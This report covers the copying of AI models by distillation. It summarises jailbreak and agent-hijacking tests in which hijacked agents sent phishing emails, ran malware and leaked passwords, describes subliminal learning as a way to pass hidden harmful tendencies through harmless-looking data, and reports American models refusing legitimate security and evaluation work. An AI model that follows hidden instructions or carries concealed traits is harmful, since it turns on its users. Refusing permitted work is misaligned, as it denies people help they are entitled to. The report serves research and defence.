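The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several models from companies accused of copying. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* also reports a large gap, giving ranges of 95–100% and 5–12% for requests such as phishing messages and malware.

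CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The ratio doesn't show how often agents followed the instructions, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

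CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI made the requests directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an overtly malicious purpose.

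The French safety group SaferAI found even fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The results are compatible if the model refuses mainly when a request states a bad purpose, regardless of how dangerous the task is. In that case, a test of only openly malicious requests would make the model look much safer than it is.

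| Model | Tester | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1-0528** | CAISI, 2025 | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Responded to 94% | US models responded to 8% |
| **GLM-5.2** | CAISI, 2026 | 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most | None given in numbers |
| **GLM-5.2** | CAISI, 2026 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models | US models answered far fewer |
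| **GLM-5.2** | CAISI, 2026 | Hijacking with 31 public attacks | Never hijacked | More resistant than other open-weight models, less than closed US ones, in a harder test |
| **GLM-5.2** | SaferAI, 2026 | Offensive cyber and biology tasks | Refused none | Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test |
| **Kimi K3** | UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | Building exploits and attacking a simulated network | Safeguards did not stop it | US models had their outer filters switched off |
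| **GLM-5.3** | Anthropic, 2026 | Simple ways around its safeguards | Worked 64–100% of the time | None worked on Claude with its safeguards |

In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added filters. This realistically compares what users can obtain, but it can't show which models have better refusal training. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service, which might have blocked more requests.

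In the test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, but the test does not show whether an American model would have refused.

Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it compared GLM-5.3 with Claude models that had their safeguards on. But the conclusion that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak fits what CAISI and SaferAI found in the model's predecessor.

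Fewer refusals can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping.

### Other explanations for weak scores

A poor safety score does not show that a model's developer distilled it from another model. The developer may have done less refusal training. Any later fine-tuning could also have weakened the refusals, whoever wrote the data.

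DeepSeek's models illustrate the problem. The American agencies' list of DeepSeek's alleged sources includes no obvious source for the original R1's reasoning. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, though some web pages it collected contained such text. The statement doesn't cover later fine-tuning or other companies' models, so it doesn't rule out distillation, but R1-0528 could have scored just as badly without distillation.

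The evidence on GLM-5.2 is no clearer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was apparently more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. If Graphistry is right, a distilled model can have better safeguards than its competitors; otherwise, GLM-5.2's willingness to build exploits has a cause other than distillation.

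To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train the same starting model twice on the same prompts, once with a teacher's answers and once with answers from people. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests before training, 70% after learning from the teacher and 72% after learning from people. Fine-tuning itself would then account for 18 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the teacher's answers for the other two. CAISI could not make this comparison for DeepSeek or Z.ai, because the companies have not disclosed their training data.

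### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a trait that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

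Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, apparently because OpenAI trained both from the same initial weights.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting model matters. Its output on a number task is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. Both weights start at 0. Raising b to 1 produces a teacher that prefers cats, and also raises its output on the number task to 1. A student then trains to match that output.

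| | Output on the number task | Weights after training | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student with the same design and starting weights** | a + b | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Student from another family** | a | a = 1, b = 0 | 0 |

In a student of the same design, both weights affect the number task equally, so training raises both, and the student gains half of the teacher's preference for cats. The student from another family can match the teacher's numbers without changing the weight b.

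The same reasoning works for a model with many weights. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights, where Δ is a small change. Let J be a matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is

s = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. The product of this step with the teacher's own change is

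Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Their proof covers only one small training step and does not show how much of a given trait will pass to the student. It also assumes that both models use their weights in the same way. The five-thousandth weight in Qwen has a different function from the five-thousandth in Claude, so a change to one has no counterpart in the other.

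The size of the effect in practice is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If so, a copier that trains all of a student's weights may see little of the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the GPT results harder to explain, so the paper focuses on models with published weights.

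Subliminal learning could pass on good traits as well as bad ones. If a developer trains one version of its model on another version's answers, the trained version might pick up the other's caution, but also a flaw that no inspection of the answers would reveal. Someone who has altered a published model to be harmful could also pass that tendency to other versions of it through harmless-looking data.

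A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers should not expect it to pick up traits, good or bad, that aren't visible in the text, because the two models have different starting weights. But a student model from any family can learn its teacher's tone, opinions or habit of giving warnings if the answers show them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge behind

A model can't be tricked into revealing knowledge it doesn't have, so some developers try to make models forget dangerous material, a process called unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that current methods mostly suppress the knowledge. The model stops giving the dangerous answers, but a few steps of fine-tuning bring them back.

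Lee and colleagues first tried an idealised method of unlearning. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never been trained on the material. The first model's answers came to resemble the second's, but fine-tuning could still restore the knowledge, so some of it must have remained in the weights.

They then trained a new student, with random starting weights, to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the suppressed ones, because the hidden knowledge no longer affected the teacher's answers enough for the student to learn it, and the student started with none.

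Training a large model from random weights takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, which damages wanted and unwanted abilities alike, and then trains the damaged copy on the undamaged model's outputs. More noise removes the hidden knowledge more thoroughly but requires more training to restore the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, while using 60–80% of the computing. It also made unlearning more robust on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

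Starting weights explain the apparent conflict between this finding and subliminal learning, in which a student acquires something that its teacher's answers don't show. A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can move towards the teacher in hidden ways, but one that starts from random weights has to learn almost everything from the answers.

How much unlearning helps against an uncooperative copier depends on the copier's method.

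| What the copier does | Effect of the developer's unlearning |
|---|---|
| **Steals a model with ordinary unlearning** | Little, because brief fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
| **Steals a model treated with UNDO** | Good, until the thief teaches it the material from another source |
| **Trains a new model from random weights on the answers alone** | Good, because neither the teacher nor the student supplies the knowledge |
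| **Trains an existing model on the answers** | The student gains no dangerous knowledge from the teacher but keeps what it already had |

Most copiers take an existing model and train it to imitate the developer's. If the existing model learned about dangerous viruses from the web, imitating a model that had this knowledge removed won't erase it. Unlearning therefore protects best against copying when the developer's model is the only practical source of the knowledge, for example because it was trained on unpublished laboratory records. The drawback for the developer is that legitimate customers lose access to the same knowledge.

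### Safeguards that a copier adds

A copy does not inherit the original model's filters or monitoring, or the original developer's power to withdraw it. Trained refusals are also largely lost when the copier collects only harmless answers. But a copier can build its own safeguards, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3. Commercial developers have reasons to do so, since business customers want predictable products and governments may hold a company responsible for misuse.

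*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to restore refusals after fine-tuning has damaged them. It uses two teachers. On harmful prompts, the student learns from the original model, which still refuses. On ordinary prompts, it learns from the damaged model, which has the new skill that the developer wants to keep. For each token, the training compares the student's probabilities p with the appropriate teacher's probabilities q. Computing this for the whole vocabulary is expensive, so the method treats only the K most likely tokens separately and groups the rest together. Written as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss is

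L = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) + q_rest ln(q_rest / p_rest),

where the sum runs over those K tokens and "rest" is the total probability of all the others.

The method suits a copier who began with an open model that already refused harmful requests, because the original version can serve as the safety teacher. A copier who began with a raw pre-trained model lacks such a teacher and could instead ask a hosted model harmful questions and train on its refusals, but the experiment with o1-mini suggests that this can backfire. The copier would also have to test the result, and a company in a hurry may prefer to use that time and staff to develop new abilities.

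A copier's own safeguards also give little protection once it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. CAISI notes that GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks does not stop someone who runs the model privately and edits it. A thief or a military unit that wants help with attacks has no reason to add refusals.

The copier also chooses what its model will avoid. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that, on average, its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English matched about 7%. Some of this agreement may come from the Chinese text in its training data, but American models are an unlikely source. A developer in China has to satisfy Chinese rules whether or not it copies, and it may care more about those rules than about the refusals an American company would have wanted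 the copy to keep.

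## Protecting a model that must answer queries

A company that sells access to a model has to give useful answers to strangers, any of whom may be collecting training data. The encryption and tamper detection that protect a drone's model don't help, because someone can train a student model on the answers without access to the weights. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof that one customer wants for research and another wants for training a competing model. If the provider leaves out steps, the proof becomes less useful to both.

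Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measures this conflict with two numbers, where S is a score on some test:

E = S(student trained on protected answers) / S(student trained on ordinary answers)

C = 1 − S(teacher with protection) / S(teacher without protection)

E measures how much of the copying survives the defence, and C measures how much the defence harms customers. The provider wants both to be low. Blank answers would teach a student nothing, but they would raise C to 1.

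### Checking customers and their queries

A provider can refuse customers it doesn't trust. In February 2026 Anthropic reported stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types copiers had exploited most. Such checks make false accounts more expensive, but a reseller can replace each banned account with a new one. A developer that buys other people's conversations with the model needs no account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct collection.

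Providers also search for suspicious patterns in what customers ask. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested campaigns that hid 50 cooperating accounts among real chatbot users, with each account sending no more queries than a typical user. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with similar interests caught campaigns built from standard sets of problems in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

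Most of the detectors failed when copiers mixed in ordinary prompts, though one still caught 50–96% of these padded campaigns. None caught a campaign made of real users' prompts with extra weight on useful subjects. But campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement it got from an easily detected campaign.

Better software can't fully solve the problem, because honest customers also act in groups. Students share homework, and companies run the same script from several accounts. Suppose an honest group whose queries are statistically identical to a campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. A test that raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks can then catch the campaign in at most

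α / π

of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 50%, the test catches the campaign at most 2% of the time. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

The copiers' accounts made up 14–50% of each group that Khilar tested. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable. Fifty copiers' accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, far below that level.

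The timing of requests provides separate evidence that accounts share software. If eight copies of a program take turns using forty accounts, the number of busy accounts stays nearly constant, whereas it would rise and fall with forty independent people. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used such patterns to extend a list of known offenders. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked another account from the campaign above an unrelated one 92–100% of the time for several kinds of software, within 20 minutes. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same patterns, so timing can't show what the accounts' owner does with the answers.

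### Withholding or changing the answer

Most providers no longer return full probabilities, and many replace a model's reasoning with a summary. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by about 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens and attributes it to limits on access to Claude's reasoning.

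This is a large reduction if it lasts, but Anthropic can count only the copying it detects. The remaining exchanges could still be useful, since a 99% cut in Alibaba's alleged 151 million would leave about 1.5 million, far more than the 1,000 examples used to train s1.

Jiang tested nine ways of shortening, rewording or falsifying answers before a customer sees them. The teacher model had 14 billion parameters, and each student model had 7 billion and trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved under the strongest setting of each method.

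| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| **Reworded as freely as possible** | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| **30% replaced with false answers** | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| **Cut off after 512 tokens** | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| **Reasoning removed** | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that substantially reduced the student model's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Program code shows how a problem is solved, so a student can learn from it without an explanation. Rewording fails because it preserves the meaning, which is what the student learns from.

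The teacher's score of 12.6% without reasoning is odd, because deleting the working from a correct solution should leave the final answer correct. The deletion may also have removed or garbled many answers, in which case the student's poor result is partly due to broken training data.

False answers hurt customers more than they hurt copiers. A copier can discard wrong solutions to problems whose answers it already knows, while an ordinary customer usually asks because they don't know the answer. Jiang's copier trained on everything it received, so one that discarded wrong solutions would probably be hurt less.

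### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher chooses words so that its answers remain useful to a reader but make poor training data for a student model. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in.

The provider first calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ would most increase its errors on a task such as mathematics. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves the weights a tiny distance in that direction, set by a small number ε. For each possible next token, it then compares the two versions:

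Δ = [ln p(token | θ + εg) − ln p(token | θ)] / ε.

A positive Δ means that the worsened proxy considers the token more likely than the original proxy does. Training on that token would therefore pull the proxy towards the worse weights. The teacher chooses its next token with probability

P(token) = (1/Z) exp[ln p_T(token)/τ + λΔ],

where p_T is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the temperature and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The provider sets the strength of the alteration with λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

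In this invented example, the temperature is 1 and the teacher is choosing between three words:

| Next word | Usual probability | λΔ | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **so** | 60% | −0.5 | 38% |
| **then** | 30% | +0.5 | 52% |
| **hence** | 10% | 0 | 10% |

Any of the three could sensibly continue the sentence, but the altered teacher is more likely to choose the one that would mislead the proxy. The effects of thousands of such choices add up over a long solution.

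Savani and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the proxy. When the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, training on its answers made the student worse. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's score fell to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that, at a milder setting, the teacher lost 20% of its accuracy and the student lost about 40%. This compares well with other methods, but few customers would accept a model that is a fifth less accurate.

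A copier can also respond. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, analyse the contest mathematically. Let v be the value of an answer to the student. The provider's best alteration multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(−λv), and the copier's best response is to multiply its weight in training by e^(ηv), where η is how strongly the copier favours valuable answers. The combined factor is

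e^((η − λ)v).

If η equals λ, the factor is 1 and the alteration has no effect. A real copier can't cancel it exactly, because it has to estimate v and can't give weight to answers it never received. Even so, students that gave more weight to valuable answers were about 50% more accurate than those that treated all answers equally. Some altered answers were easy to recognise as worthless, such as one solution that broke off and repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

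Allouah and colleagues also propose a faster defence, Product-of-Experts, which combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a small proxy student. On school mathematics problems it added about 1.6 times the teacher's running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative, and its written reasoning was better. Its protection was weaker, but the difference narrowed considerably against students that reweighted the answers. Javaheri and colleagues found that defences that look effective right after distillation can fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

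### Marking answers to recognise a copy

A watermark may help prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In one version that Liu and colleagues tested, the software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary. It adds 2 to the logits of those tokens, which multiplies their odds by about 7.4. When many tokens are about equally likely, the chance that the model picks a selected one rises from 25% to 71%. The selection changes at every step, so readers don't notice any one word being favoured.

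To check whether a student has inherited the preference, the provider collects n tokens from it, counts the number k that the key would have selected, and calculates

z = (k − 0.25n) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × n).

By chance, about 250 of every 1,000 tokens would match. A count of 300 gives a z-score of 3.7, which should happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. The same proportion in 10,000 tokens gives a z-score of 11.5, so enough text makes even a weak mark convincing evidence. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent. If a student model repeats the same phrases, the test counts one coincidence many times and may wrongly identify the model as a copy.

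### Ten defences against the same copying methods

Most researchers test a defence against one kind of copier. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues published a benchmark of six copying methods and ten defences. Each main test used 1,000 queries to the teacher, the model being copied. When they compared copying methods, the teacher had 70 billion parameters and the students, the models trained to copy it, had 8 billion. They measured similarity with an automatic score of how closely a student's wording matches the teacher's, where 1 means identical answers.

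| Copying method | How it works | Average accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SeqKD** | Trains on the teacher's answers to a fixed set of prompts | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| **SODA** | Also trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| **Model Leeching** | Uses prompt templates and keeps only the essential answer | 61.1% | 0.07 |
| **QEDKS** | Expands a few starting questions with templates and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.35 |
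| **LoRD** | Repeatedly compares the student's attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.4% | 0.29 |
| **GAD** | Trains the student to fool a program that tells its answers from the teacher's | 55.8% | 0.15 |

The more elaborate methods did no better than plain SeqKD. Liu and colleagues then tested the defences with a 72-billion-parameter teacher and 7-billion-parameter students, using three of the copying methods, or two for the query detectors. Among the detectors, MMD compares the overall mix of queries with ordinary traffic, PRADA examines the distances between queries, and SEAT looks for pairs that are unusually alike. Among the other defences, DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer to make its answers less useful to a student, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer.

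| Defence | What the figures show | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMD** | Batches of queries caught | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| **PRADA** | Batches of queries caught | 5% | 0% | Not tested |
| **SEAT** | Batches of queries caught | 5% | 100% | Not tested |
| **Antidistillation sampling** | Change in student's accuracy, in points | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| **DOGe** | Change in student's accuracy, in points | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
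| **Trace Rewriting** | Change in student's accuracy, in points | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

MMD and SEAT easily caught QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions look unlike normal traffic. MMD, SEAT and PRADA each missed nearly all of SeqKD's natural-looking queries. PRADA also wrongly flagged one of the four legitimate batches, but four batches are too few to estimate how often the detectors would wrongly flag real customers.

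Antidistillation sampling clearly weakened the QEDKS student but slightly improved the SODA student. SODA trains on the difference between two answers, so a flaw that harms a student trained by simple imitation may affect it less. The provider sees only the queries, so it can't choose a defence to suit the copier's training method.

The three watermarks were unreliable. A mark called ADFP left no signal in two of the students and almost none in the third, and GINSEW's signal was negligible in all three. Radioactivity, the mark described above, had a worse problem, because its test flagged QEDKS students whether they had trained on marked or unmarked answers. In both cases, the test gave odds of about 1 in 40 million that the pattern was a coincidence. A provider that relied on this result would have accused an innocent developer and been nearly certain it was right.

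The tenth defence, DuFFin, asks a suspect model 508 questions and counts how often it agrees with the teacher. Liu and colleagues compared three copies with four other models. The copy agreed with the teacher more often than the other model in only two of the twelve pairings. The model that agreed most was a smaller, related model from the same developer. Including it makes the comparison an unfair test of whether DuFFin can spot copies, but such a model could realistically be falsely accused of being a copy.

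Copiers can try to remove a watermark by rewording the answers, but this damages the training data. When Liu and colleagues translated Radioactivity's watermarked answers into French and back, the accuracy of the student model trained on them fell from 58.1% to 48.6%.

These student models may have been too small, and the campaigns too short, to show how well the defences would work against a large company. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, which suggests that the students learned little, so the defences had little to prevent. Millions of queries might also leave a stronger mark. The benchmark is better evidence that a defence's success against one copying method is a poor guide to its success against another.

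### The American agencies' advice and the honest suspect

The September 2026 advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies take three measures:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with the traffic of a large business.
- Subtly alter the responses to suspected copiers, so that they gain less from their campaigns.
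- Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access, because one company may see only part of a campaign.

The argument for secretly altering answers is that a banned copier knows to open another account, while a deceived one may waste money training on bad data. But the agencies also report that copiers automatically switch to another route when blocked and check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures. Honest customers rarely check as carefully, so they are less likely to notice altered answers.

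When copiers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. Khilar quotes one provider's claim that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of accounts. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 900 of them but also flags 0.1% of the honest accounts. It would wrongly flag 999 accounts, more than the 900 it correctly caught.

A customer can at least answer an open accusation. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous complaint on the technology forum Hacker News in November 2026. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The company supposedly trained no models, and the writer suspected that its automated benchmarks had prompted the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story, and Anthropic had not commented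 by 26 November. The writer's explanation is plausible, given how Khilar's detector reacted to honest benchmarking. If Anthropic had secretly altered Claude's answers instead, the company might have blamed its own software for the errors.

Secretly altering answers could do more damage when the suspected copier is a safety researcher. Such researchers send thousands of similar and unusual prompts, often ask for reasoning, and may use several accounts. Altered answers could make a model look less capable of something dangerous than it is, and the researcher would unknowingly publish the wrong result. A provider could exempt registered researchers, but copiers have already exploited security research programmes to open accounts. Registered researchers also couldn't check what unregistered customers receive. Secretly altering answers is easier to justify when separate evidence, such as a stolen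 payment card, connects an account to a copier.

### Keeping a model back

A provider can prevent outsiders from distilling a new model by not letting them query it. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a radar's wartime reserve mode. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, but the restriction also protects against copying. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

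The comparison with a reserve mode is imperfect because a radar crew keeps its reserve mode secret and unused, while Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its partners used it. Rivals therefore knew that such a model was possible, which helps in building one. Each partner also adds an account that someone could misuse or steal.

Limited use makes rare faults harder to find. A fault that occurs independently once in a million requests has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 requests, but is almost certain to appear in ten million. If a few companies all use the model to examine software, they will also miss faults that appear in medical or legal questions.

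Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, relied on public evidence. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Wider access would have let more researchers test this directly. It would also have helped hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers outside the programme find flaws in their own software, though attackers would have had the same help.

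Two months later, Anthropic launched a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Moonshot allegedly distilled it. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricted release delays copying, but a company that needs income from a model eventually has to let customers use it.

### Laws and diplomacy

Contract terms that forbid distillation are hard to enforce abroad. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese report on American policy, describes the limits of existing US law. Prosecutors can rarely reach foreign suspects under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under trade-secret law, a company would struggle to prove that particular answers gave a competitor's model its abilities. A reliable watermark could help prove this, but a court should be wary of any test that also flags models that weren't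 trained on the company's answers.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions to punish foreign copiers. Huxiu reported in July 2026 that the House of Representatives had passed it. It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it. Hansen also called for putting the accused laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to that list in January 2025 for other reasons, and Anthropic still accused the company of distilling Claude in 2026. An export ban does little to stop a company from buying access through a reseller.

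Another bill, which has support from both parties, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks and would bring companies together to discuss defences against cyberattacks. It was still a proposal on 22 October, when Johnson (2026) described it in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance could give smaller providers a standard to follow, though it would carry no penalties.

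On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report. It recommends that the government and Congress share more information about threats, impose penalties for illicit extraction and work with allies. The report also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

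Martindale reported in September that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI. A dispute would also hurt American businesses because, as the House committees found, Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the US economy.
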